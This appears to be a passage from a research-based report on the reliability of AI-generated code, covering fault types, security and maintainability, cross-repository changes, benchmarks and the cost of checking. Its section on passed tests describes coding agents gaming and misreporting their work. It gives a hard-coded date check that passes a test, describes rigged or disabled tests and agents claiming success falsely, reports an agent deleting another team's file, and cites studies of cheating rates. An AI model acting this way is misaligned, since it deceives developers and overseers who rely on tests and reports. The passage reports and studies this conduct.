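| Testing | 4.0% | A test that expects the wrong answer |
| Documentation | 3.6% | Misleading instructions |

These are shares of the faults developers reported. They don't measure how often generated code is faulty, because nobody counted the code that worked. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Two researchers labelled each change independently, and before discussing it they agreed on at least one top-level category in only 65% of cases.

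Even so, compilers are worst at catching the largest category of errors. In one conversation, a developer wanted a program to respond to the Caps Lock key. The model passed the number 20 to a keyboard library, where 20 stands for the letter T. The function existed and accepted the number, so only someone pressing keys would have noticed the mistake. By contrast, Copilot invented a checksum, a long code that confirms a download is genuine, while updating a security library. The updated script would have rejected the correct file, which would have been inconvenient but easy to notice.

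The faults researchers found depended on where they looked. Fundamentally wrong approaches turned up 54 times in the conversations but only seven times in the GitHub changes, probably because developers notice them before saving the code. Maintainability problems account for about an eighth of the faults, yet 95% of the interviewees mentioned them. Half of the interviewees complained about duplicated code, the same fault as the library's second list of closed days. Developers rarely note in a project's history that they are cleaning up a model's code, so the written record may well understate maintainability problems.

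Tufano and colleagues could identify the cause of 186 faults. The developer's prompt caused 70 of them, most often because it left out a requirement. The most common causes on the model's side were losing context in a long conversation (28), inventing functions (27) and failing to follow instructions (24). One developer asked for a feature, got it, and asked for an extension, then had to point out that the model had deleted the first feature.

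The interviewees disagreed about whether generated code contains the same mistakes people make. Eight of the 20 thought that many of the faults resemble human ones, but nearly all had also seen bugs they considered specific to AI. Three compared the faults to those of junior developers and said senior colleagues would not make them. All but one described valid code with errors that are hard to spot by reading. These are impressions, since the study did not collect human faults for comparison.

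### Security flaws and poor structure

Code can do everything its users want and still contain a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) gives the example of a web page that takes the name of an image from the web address and sends back the file. Gemini's version worked for ordinary names, but a visitor who typed a path such as "../../etc/passwd" could get a private file from elsewhere on the server. The version from IBM's watsonx used a function that blocks this. Both versions would pass a test that requests an ordinary image.

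Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. All seven produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were rated critical or high severity. Earlier researchers had written the tasks to invite particular weaknesses, and 75 of the 81 target a weakness that the study rates as critical or high, so even a tool that failed at random would produce mostly severe flaws. The researchers also relied on GPT-4o to look for half of the 12 weaknesses, so some of the findings may be wrong. The experiment shows that these tools didn't reliably write secure code unless someone asked for it, but it doesn't measure how often they would write insecure code in everyday work.

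Morkonda and colleagues review three comparisons with human programmers, all using older tools, and the results are mixed. Asare and colleagues found that models produced about as many vulnerabilities as human developers. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference. None of this supports the belief that generated code is much less secure than human code, though human code is itself not very secure.

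The evidence against generated code is stronger when it comes to structure. A code smell is a sign that code will be hard to maintain, such as a function that runs for pages. Paul and colleagues had Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon write Java programs, then automatically counted the smells in those programs and in human solutions to the same tasks. The generated programs had 63% more smells on average, ranging from 42% more for Falcon to 85% more for Codex. The gap was widest inside individual functions (73%) and much narrower in how the program was divided into parts (21%). It also grew as the tasks became more complex.

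The human solutions came from textbooks and highly rated Stack Overflow answers, so they are probably tidier than what most programmers write day to day. The models are also old. A smell is only a warning sign, and human judges often disagree about smells. The result is good evidence that these models wrote messier code than careful experts, but weaker evidence about how today's models compare with ordinary programmers.

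### Why a passed test can prove less than it seems

Developers usually take a passed test as a sign that the code is right. A test covers only a few cases, but a programmer who is trying to solve the problem will rarely get those cases right by accident while getting most others wrong. That reasoning breaks down if the author is trying to satisfy the test itself. The library's test expects a fee of 40 cents for a book due on a Friday and returned on the Monday. An agent that can read the test could write this:

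```python
if due_date == date(2026, 11, 6) and return_date == date(2026, 11, 9):
    return 40
```

An agent asked to change a membership fee could write code that charges the new fee only to the member used in the test. The test passes, but every other member pays the old fee. The agent could also change the test's expected answer or disable the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". The name comes from training, where developers reward a model for code that passes checks. A shortcut that passes earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the model becomes more likely to take shortcuts.

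Some invented numbers show how much it can matter when an agent rigs test results. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, and the tests pass all 70 of the right ones and catch 24 of the 30 wrong ones. A developer who merges whatever passes will merge 76 changes, of which 6, or about one in 13, are wrong. If the agent rigs half of the 24 failures so that they pass, the developer will merge 88 changes, of which 18, or about one in five, are wrong, even though the tests are no worse than before.

 

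Some models cheat far more often than others when run as agents. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated. The shares are averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, under 1%, and the seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, over 60%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

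Gray Swan counts more than rigged tests as cheating. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan's rates therefore don't show how often everyday code changes involve rigged tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real-world coding sessions.

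Agents' instructions and what they see other agents do also affect how often they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Developers who tell agents only to get the tests passing may therefore be encouraging them to cheat.

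Cheating also distorts the benchmarks that developers might use to decide how much to trust a model. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that were given a bug to fix and found the later fix in the project's saved history. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

### Have newer models made fewer errors?

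Newer models generally solve far more programming tasks. Spracklen and colleagues cite a rise in success rates on coding prompts from 25% in June 2021 to 96% in April 2024, and models have since begun repairing real projects.

The lowest rate of invented package names has not followed the same trend. It was 3.59% in 2024 and 3.63% in Churilov's test two years later. The two studies extracted package names differently, which could hide a small improvement but probably not a large one. Leading models that anyone can download did improve. DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.8%, compared with an average of 21.7% for the downloadable models of 2024. Churilov tested no model released after March 2026, so the rate for the strongest current models may be lower.

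The studies of security and structure by Morkonda and colleagues and by Paul and colleagues each cover one generation of tools, so they can't establish a trend. Rates of cheating differ even between models that one company released within a week. Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, dated November 12, 2026, and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, dated November 18. A developer who switches between them to save money or time also changes how reliably a passed test shows that the code works.

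## Why are large, interdependent projects harder?

In a small program, a coding agent can read everything its change might affect, but in a large one, a change that works in the edited file can break code the agent never opened. Agents now solve most well-described problems within a single project, but they do worse when one request needs matching changes in several places. In a test published in September 2026, the best of seven agents completed 42.5% of requests that spanned two or three repositories, although it got at least one repository right in 83% of them.

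### A price in cents instead of dollars

Suppose an online shop's pricing module has a function, "get_price", that returns the price of a mug in dollars, as 12.50. A developer asks an agent to make it return whole cents, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately and the small errors add up. Billing, reporting and a mobile app depend on this function. Billing calls it directly and multiplies the result by 100, because the card company expects cents. Reporting calls it through a helper in another file. The app has its own repository and gets the price from the shop's server.

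The agent changes the function, updates its test, finds the call in billing and removes the multiplication there. It doesn't touch the helper or the report:

```python
# pricing.py
def get_price(item):
    return item.cents              # was: item.cents / 100

# catalogue.py
def item_value(item):
    return get_price(item)

# reporting.py
revenue = sum(item_value(item) for item in sold)
```

Every test in both repositories passes:

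| Part | What its test does | Result | What happens in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Expects 1250, since the agent updated it | Pass | Returns 1250, as the developer asked |
| Billing | Checks that the card company receives 1250 cents | Pass | Charges $12.50 |
| Reporting | Uses a stand-in for "get_price" that returns 12.50 | Pass | Counts the sale as $1,250 |
| Mobile app | Reads a saved server reply that contains 12.50 | Pass | Shows a price of $1,250 |

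Programmers write stand-ins and save server replies so that a module's tests run quickly and don't fail because of a fault elsewhere. Neither the stand-in nor the saved reply changed when the real function did, so the tests for reporting and the app still check code that works in dollars.

The reviewer sees correct changes to pricing and billing, but the fault appears on customers' phones and in the next morning's revenue report. Whoever investigates the report will probably start with the reporting module, which nobody has edited for months. Most compilers would also accept the change, because 12.50 and 1250 are both numbers. A test that ran the real report with the real pricing function would have caught the mistake.

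### Partial views and incomplete searches

A language model can use only the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take in at once. A window of a million tokens, or pieces of text, holds roughly 100,000 lines of code at ten tokens per line. Many whole projects would fit, but the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. A bigger window wouldn't help with the shop's app if the agent had no access to the app's repository.

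Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WideSWE*, tested how an agent performs when it can see only one repository at a time. They collected 120 real features and bug fixes that each required changes in two or three repositories. On 89 of these tasks, they ran the same agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, either on all the repositories together or on each one separately. It completed 40% of the tasks when it could see all the repositories and 36% when it could see only one at a time. The gap was wider for new features, at 43% against 32%. In a task from the Ansible project, the agent that could see only one repository guessed wrongly how the other worked and wrote code that didn't work with it.

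Bug fixes showed the opposite pattern. The agent completed 45% of them when it worked on each repository separately and 34% when it worked on the repositories together. With less to do in each run, it was less likely to forget a repository. So more context can make an agent less successful, at least when it comes with more work.

An agent that has access to all the code still has to find the relevant parts, usually by searching for words. A search for "get_price" finds the pricing, billing and catalogue files. It misses the reporting module, which gets the price through a helper called "item_value" and doesn't contain "get_price" itself. To find that module, the agent has to notice that the helper passes the price on and then search for "item_value" too. *Update from Hell*, a 2026 study of agents that adapt projects to new versions of the packages they use, reports that an agent may make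 this kind of mistake, identifying the relevant change in the package but missing the helpers and function calls that the change affects.

Large projects also contain more text that matches a search by accident. For an experiment in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), researchers added clutter to a program without changing what it did. Claude Opus searched for a keyword from the bug report and was misled by useless lines containing the same word.

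A bug report gives an agent at least a keyword to search for. *SWE-sweep* (2026) had agents look for bugs without a report, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found and fixed only 4.7% of them.

Better search has helped only a little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 370 tasks, most of them set in large organisations' code. The share of tasks where a search found at least one needed file rose from 33% to 56%, but the overall score barely changed, perhaps because finding one file is of little use when a task needs several.

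Much of the difficulty remains even when a model knows exactly which files to edit. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) found that models did best when they chose a few whole files to read, rather than receiving compressed code or the results of an automatic retriever. GPT-5.6 resolved 43.7% of issues this way, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 46.7%. When the models were given the files changed in the real fix, GPT-5.6's rate rose by 5.7 points and Claude's did not improve, so each model still left about half the issues unresolved.

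Being able to try out a change seems to matter more than being given the right files. In *SWE-GPU-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the files they needed to edit and asked for the whole change in one pass. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% of the tasks this way, and 58.3% when it had to find the files itself but could build the program and run tests. These results don't show how much it helps to know about distant callers, because the files that developers edit don't include every file they had to understand.

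### Rules nobody wrote down

The shop's engineers never change the meaning of a value the app reads, because customers keep old versions of the app on their phones for months. To send prices in cents, they add a new value, "price_cents", and leave "price" in dollars. They learned this rule from an earlier mistake and never wrote it down. An agent could infer it only from past changes, and even a perfect search for code that reads "price" wouldn't show which versions customers still use.

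Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private company code with rules of this sort, but includes only rules an agent could reasonably discover. One task is to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own rate, some need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score across all the tasks, 38.8%. There were only ten tasks, each run eight times, so the result depends heavily on which tasks Specific Labs picked.

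Agents also write new code for jobs the project already does, as the library's agent did with its own list of closed days. Suppose the shop has a helper function that converts stored amounts into display prices and accounts for the yen having no smaller unit. An agent that doesn't find this function may write code for the product page that divides every amount by 100. Dollar prices would look right and the tests would pass because they only use dollars, but Japanese customers would see a ¥1,250 mug priced at ¥12.50.

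*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues that found agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code in one Python project, crewAI. Farrag also describes a reviewer catching this problem after an agent changed one file of a note-taking program. The reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function". That function was already in a file the agent hadn't touched.

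Many projects now keep an instruction file that describes conventions and the layout of the code, for agents to read before they begin. The file can record unwritten rules, but somebody has to know those rules and keep the file up to date. According to studies that Farrag reviews, such files barely change success on benchmarks, and they raise the share of merged pull requests in some projects while lowering it in others. Old files can also mislead agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol with instructions that conflicted with the existing code, and found that the models could follow the outdated instructions over the code. If the shop's file still listed prices as being in dollars, an agent might put the old fault back.

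### Right in one file, wrong for its callers

*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) measured how often generated code breaks its callers during refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Five model configurations produced 1,455 complete new versions of 150 Java files, chosen partly because other code depended on them. The researchers' tool detected at least one broken caller in 7.3% of the versions.

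The same tool rated 93.8% of the versions as high risk, but that label covers many changes to a file's links with other code, including harmless ones. Tests gave a clear result for only 65 versions. Of these, 60 passed, including 50 that the tool had rated high risk. The 7.3% figure is more informative, although it leaves out broken callers that the tool couldn't detect.

A caller can also break because someone else changes the project while the agent is working. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tested this by changing the name, required inputs or type of result of each of 12 helper functions in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Meanwhile, an agent working from a copy made before the change added a feature that used the helper. The experiment was built to make the two pieces of work clash, and they did in 105 of 108 runs. A message telling the agent about the other change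 fixed 89 of the 108 runs, so most of the failures came from missing information.

Sometimes the harm appears only after later changes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project whose developer had defined a set of number types once for a whole module. An agent given the same task changed only the lines that the tests exercised, and both versions passed those tests. Later code in the project relied on the module-wide definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair, because the project's developers wrote that later code to fit their own solution. Still, the shop could have the same problem if an agent repaired today's revenue report but left "item_value", which returns cents, without the unit in its name.

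Tests that an agent writes for its own code can repeat the agent's misunderstanding. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, two parts of Sentry, a service that records software errors, had to exchange structured details about an error. The agent made both parts exchange only the error's name and made the same mistake in its tests, so the tests matched the faulty code.

Changes in what code does are harder to carry through a project than changes in how tests are set up. Switching from dollars to cents, for example, changes behaviour but leaves every function name as it was. In *Update from Hell*, four configurations of GPT-5.5 all failed on 52.7% of the upgrade tasks whose tests combined several changes in behaviour, compared with 17.0% of those whose tests needed only new sample data or setup.

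### The arithmetic of many rules

An agent that seldom breaks any particular rule can still break at least one rule quite often. Suppose 30 of the shop's rules apply to a change, and the agent respects each with a probability of 0.98. If the rules are independent, the probability that it respects them all is the product of 30 such numbers:

- 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55
- 0.998³⁰ ≈ 0.94

Reducing the agent's chance of breaking each rule from 2% to 0.2% would cut the share of its changes that break something from nearly half to about one in seventeen. The improvement would be hard to notice on any single rule, but it would let a maintainer merge much more of the agent's work as is.

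The calculation assumes that every rule is equally easy to follow and that mistakes are independent, so breaking one rule makes the agent neither more nor less likely to break another. In practice, mistakes probably come in clusters. Suppose the agent reads the project's guidelines in nine changes out of ten and then respects each rule with a probability of 0.998. In the remaining change it misses the guidelines, and the probability drops to 0.82. Its average is still 0.98 per rule, but it respects all 30 rules in about 85% of changes, because most of its mistakes fall in the same few changes. With the same average, the figure could range from 40%, if the agent never broke more than one rule at a time, to 98%, if it always broke all the rules or none.

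Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check with repositories instead of rules. In tasks with two repositories, the best agent got 63.1% of the repositories right. If its successes were independent, it would have completed 0.631², or 40%, of the tasks, and it completed 43%. In tasks with three repositories, it got 66.7% of them right, so it would have completed 30% of the tasks, and it completed 38%. Successes seem to cluster a little, though only 13 tasks had three repositories. The agent got a slightly higher share of repositories right in the larger tasks but completed a smaller share of those tasks, because more repositories had to be right at once.

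### What SWE-bench measured and what replaced it

SWE-bench, released in 2023, was the best-known early benchmark to use whole repositories. Each task came from a problem that developers had reported and fixed in one of 12 Python projects. The model received the report and the code from before the fix. Its answer counted as correct if it passed both the tests for the fix and the tests that had passed before, none of which the model could see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers remove flawed tasks, which left a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified.

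By February 2026, the best score on that set was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the task description didn't mention. Also, every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory, because its developers had trained it on public code that contained them.

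SWE-bench Verified is also a weak test of cross-module reasoning, which is working out how a change in one part of a program affects the parts that depend on it. According to *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), only 14.2% of its tasks required changes to two or more files. For its successor, SWE-bench Pro, the share is 85.6%. In the tasks that *SWE-Proof* (2026) used, the average fix was 14.3 lines long for SWE-bench Verified and 145.5 for SWE-bench Pro.

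Scores on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation to use the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, so a high score can overstate a model's ability. Others require details that no one could have inferred from the request, so a capable model can fail them.

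The table lists recent scores. Sizes are averages, except for WideSWE, where they are medians and include tests and documentation.

| Benchmark | What a task requires | Size of the original change | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported problem in one Python project | 14 lines, 1.25 files | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix or extend one project | 146 lines, 3.4 files | 80.3% |
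| SWE-GPU-Bench | Change software for graphics chips | 179 lines, 3.7 files | 58.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| WideSWE | Make one change across two or three repositories | 416 lines, 13 files | 42.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Real-SWE | Change a company's private code | Not published | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Scores fall as the changes get bigger, but the benchmarks also differ in subject, the models they tested and how strict their tests are. Nobody ran WideSWE on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do considerably better. *RoadmapBench* (2026) has much larger tasks, in which agents upgrade a program from one release to the next. Half of the original changes touched more than 50 files.

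Comparisons within a benchmark avoid some of these problems. In SWE-GPU-Bench, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 37.5% of tasks that needed changes to one or two files and 21.4% of those that needed five or more. Chen and colleagues give this breakdown only for older models. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that an agent solved 81.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when it changed one to four lines and 41.7% when it changed more than 100. After the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was for other models, the number of lines no longer made a significant difference. That adjustment may hide a real effect, since a task may have been hard for the other models because it needed a large change.

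### Repository size in code reviews

In a study from October 2026, Farrag examined whether reviewers have to supply more knowledge of the existing code when a repository is large. A program searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories for the names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change. It found them in 6.5% of the comments, compared with the 1.1% to 1.4% that would have matched by chance. The true share is probably higher, since the program missed more than half of such references in a sample that Farrag checked.

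The odds that a comment named something outside the change rose by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. If 5% of comments did so in a repository of 100 files, we would expect about 6.6% to do so in a repository of 1,000. Most of the rise came between small repositories and those with a few thousand files. The estimate for larger repositories is too imprecise to show whether the rise continues.

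Reviews of human pull requests followed almost the same pattern. In repositories with both human and agent pull requests, the factor was 1.40 for agents and 1.41 for people. In Farrag's main comparison, which adjusts for differences between repositories, the rise was slightly steeper for agents, but that difference disappeared under other reasonable adjustments. Larger projects therefore seem harder for both people and agents to change, and these review comments don't show that size affects agents more.

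They don't show that agents are equally affected, either. Larger repositories contain more helpers and conventions for a reviewer to mention, even if the contributor knew about all of them. Many of the agents' pull requests also came from the accounts of developers who knew the project and may have corrected the work before submitting it. And reviewers can mention only what they remember, so if the shop's reviewer had forgotten the revenue report, the pull request that broke it would have no such comment.

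### The Coleman Parkes survey

In July and August 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex codebases. Undo sponsored the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, so it benefits if companies believe that generated code causes more faults.

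Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81% of the leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% of the leaders said releases came no faster than before AI. Stokel-Walker links these problems to undocumented dependencies in old systems, which often only experienced engineers understand.

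That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't test it, because it included no companies with small or simple codebases for comparison. A large company may well have dozens of incidents in six months, so it could easily have one linked to AI. The debugging hours don't show a change either, because there is no figure from before the tools arrived. The survey is better evidence of what leaders with complex systems believe than of how much harder those systems are for agents.

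### Success in very large codebases

Agents do complete difficult work in some of the largest public projects. SWE-GPU-Bench includes tasks from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and more than half of its tasks require changes in at least two programming languages. GPT-6 Astra solved most of them, and all of its changes compiled. When the older GPT-5.2 had to write each change in one pass, fewer than half of its changes compiled. On these tasks, current models have largely stopped making mistakes that a compiler catches, and most of their remaining failures are code that compiles but fails a test.

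*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 89.4% of tasks on a benchmark of changes to existing repositories, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 84.4%. Anthropic's engineers have also used agents for migrations, which can mean changing the same thing in thousands of places. Agents suit this work if each place needs a similar edit and the result can be tested against the old program's behaviour. In such cases, the number of files is a poor guide to difficulty. Changing one pricing function can be riskier than renaming it in a thousand files, because the compiler or a test will usually catch a name the agent missed.

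Agents also break existing behaviour less often than you might expect from their low scores on WideSWE. The best agent kept all the existing tests passing in 91% of the repositories, and most of its failures came from new behaviour that was missing or wrong. But the shop's existing tests for reporting and the app would also have kept passing despite the $1,250 mug, so some of those repositories may contain similar faults.

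## What does checking cost, and when does it cancel the time saved?

Generated code saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing take less time than writing the code by hand. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Trials with small, self-contained tasks found large time savings. Developers probably save more time with today's tools, but more of the checking now falls on the colleagues who review their changes.

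### The steps of checking

Suppose a developer at the online shop has to check the agent's change to "get_price", which made the function return cents instead of dollars. A thorough check has five steps:

1. Read the change. The agent edited the pricing function and its test, and removed a multiplication by 100 from billing.
2. Rebuild the reasoning. Billing used to convert dollars into cents. If it still did, the shop would charge $1,250 for a $12.50 mug, so the agent was right to remove the multiplication.
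3. Compare the change with the existing code. The developer searches for other code that uses a price and follows the helper function to the revenue report.
4. Run it. The tests pass, but when the developer runs the real report, it counts one mug as $1,250.
5. Repair or discard it. The developer corrects the report and the mobile app, or throws the change away and starts again.

A developer who stopped after working out the reasoning behind the change would approve it. Searching the rest of the project is slow, and the developer can't know beforehand whether the search will find a problem.

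In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% tried to understand the approach behind them. Only 38% relied on automated tests or similar checks. More than half found it hard to review large changes or changes to several files, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

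### Why reading can take longer than writing

An experienced programmer could write this code for the library's late fees in a minute or two:

```python
late = (returned - due).days
days = [due + timedelta(days=i) for i in range(late)]
fee = 20 * sum(not calendar.closed_on(day) for day in days)
```

The code works out how many days late the book is, lists those days and charges 20 cents for each day the library was open. For a book due on Friday and returned on Monday, it charges 40 cents, which is correct. But Python's "range" starts at 0, so the code lists Friday, Saturday and Sunday instead of Saturday, Sunday and Monday. The fee is right only because the library is closed on Sunday and both lists therefore include two open days. If the member returns the book through the slot on Sunday, the code charges 40 cents, for Friday and Saturday, when the member owes 20 cents for Saturday alone.

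Whoever writes these lines has to choose a starting day, and so has some reason to think about it. A reader has to notice that a choice was made, then try several dates, because the obvious test passes with either starting day.

Määttä and colleagues cite earlier research that found code can be harder to understand, debug and repair for someone who didn't write it. They warn that carefully checking a tool's code can use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

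Checking is sometimes much quicker than writing. If a developer asks for a script that shrinks 500 photographs, they can see whether it worked by looking at the resulting files. It may take an hour to find the right function in an unfamiliar library, but only a few seconds to see that a suggested one works. Generated code saves the most time on tasks like these, where the developer would be slow to produce the answer but can quickly recognise a good one.

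### A formula for the cost

A simple formula shows when checking cancels the time saved. It gives the expected cost of using generated code, which is the average over many similar tasks:

expected cost = g + v + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × r + m × L]

Here g is the time spent prompting, v the time spent checking, and p the probability that the code is right. If the code is wrong, checking misses the fault with probability m. A caught fault takes r minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up L minutes later. The developer should compare the total with w, the total time needed to write the code by hand, including testing it and dealing with the developer's own mistakes.

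The numbers in this table are invented, with times in minutes:

| | Small task | Large-project task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (g) | 5 | 5 |
| Checking (v) | 15 | 40 |
| Probability that the code is right (p) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability that checking misses a fault (m) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Repairing a fault (r) | 50 | 60 |
| Cost of a missed fault (L) | 300 | 600 |
| **Expected cost of generated code** | **40** | **134** |
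| **Cost of writing it by hand (w)** | **60** | **90** |

The expected time for the large-project task is 5 + 40 + 0.4 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 600), or about 134 minutes. Faults that slip past the check account for 72 of those minutes, more than prompting and checking combined. Generated code would break even on this task if it were right about 80% of the time instead of 60%, though 60% would be enough on the small task.

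Better code can save only a limited amount of time if developers keep checking it just as carefully. Even if the code for the large-project task were always right, prompting and checking would still take 45 minutes, half as long as writing it by hand, because the developer wouldn't know the check was unnecessary.

Skipping the check saves v but lets every fault through. On the small task, using the code unread would take 5 + 0.2 × 300 = 65 minutes on average, which is longer than writing it by hand. For a throwaway script where a missed fault wastes only 20 minutes, using the code unread takes 9 minutes on average, and checking it first takes about 29. So it may be sensible for a developer to read every line of a billing system and none of a throwaway script.

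The formula leaves out a good deal:

- The developer has to guess p before starting, and someone who overestimates it will use generated code on tasks where it doesn't pay.
- A longer check usually catches more, so v and m don't vary independently.
- Code can be partly right, a repair can fail, and a reviewer can waste time on a fault that isn't there.
- An average hides rare disasters. Most missed faults cost little, but a security hole could cost a company far more than 600 minutes.
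- Writing code by hand teaches the developer how the program works, which makes later changes and later checks quicker.
- A developer can do other work while an agent runs, or use it for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

It also adds up everyone's minutes as though one person spent them. In a team, the developer who prompts the agent may save an hour while a colleague spends 40 minutes checking the result.

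### How much time developers spend checking

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how 21 programmers spent their time on short tasks with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. Straight afterwards, the programmers watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

The programmers spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. They spent 51.5% of the session on work they did only because of Copilot, including writing prompts, waiting for suggestions and editing them. This doesn't show that Copilot slowed them down, because nobody did the tasks without it, and about half of them had never used it before.

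The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, for instance when Copilot offered a function one line at a time and the first lines made no sense without the rest. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had verified before accepting.

Faster coding tools don't necessarily reduce the time spent checking their code. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) timed three tools as they built web applications. The slowest took an average of 14 minutes and the fastest under 7, but checking the results by hand took a similar time for all three. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. In the second survey, 82% said they were spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks on which respondents did not, on average, report spending less time. Some had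 become less cautious over the months, while others described checking as a growing burden.

Most developers believe coding agents save them time overall. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Technical staff assessed two coding agents, and in 91% of the assessments they said the agent had saved them time that week. The median saving was 10 hours. When asked what had lost them time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned verifying it. One respondent described "a point where time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings".

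The 10 hours don't include time that colleagues lost. In the same survey, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Some of this material wasn't code, and respondents could only guess whether AI had generated it. The time saved is also a guess, because nobody measured how long the work would have taken without an agent.

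### METR's 2025 trial

A randomized trial avoids some of this guesswork because chance decides which tasks a person does with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran one for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers worked on public projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. On average, these projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

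Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose randomly, with equal odds, whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, recorded many of their screens, and counted the time they reported spending both before and after a colleague reviewed the change.

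| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 2% to 39% more time. The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would help, even after using it for many hours.

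Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, and the cost formula shows how each would work. The developers knew their projects well, so they could write code quickly by hand, which lowers w. One of them said of a specialised part of a project that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". The projects' size and unwritten knowledge probably lowered p and raised v. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with it before undoing all the changes and starting again by hand. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about the AI, which would explain why they kept using it when they didn't have to.

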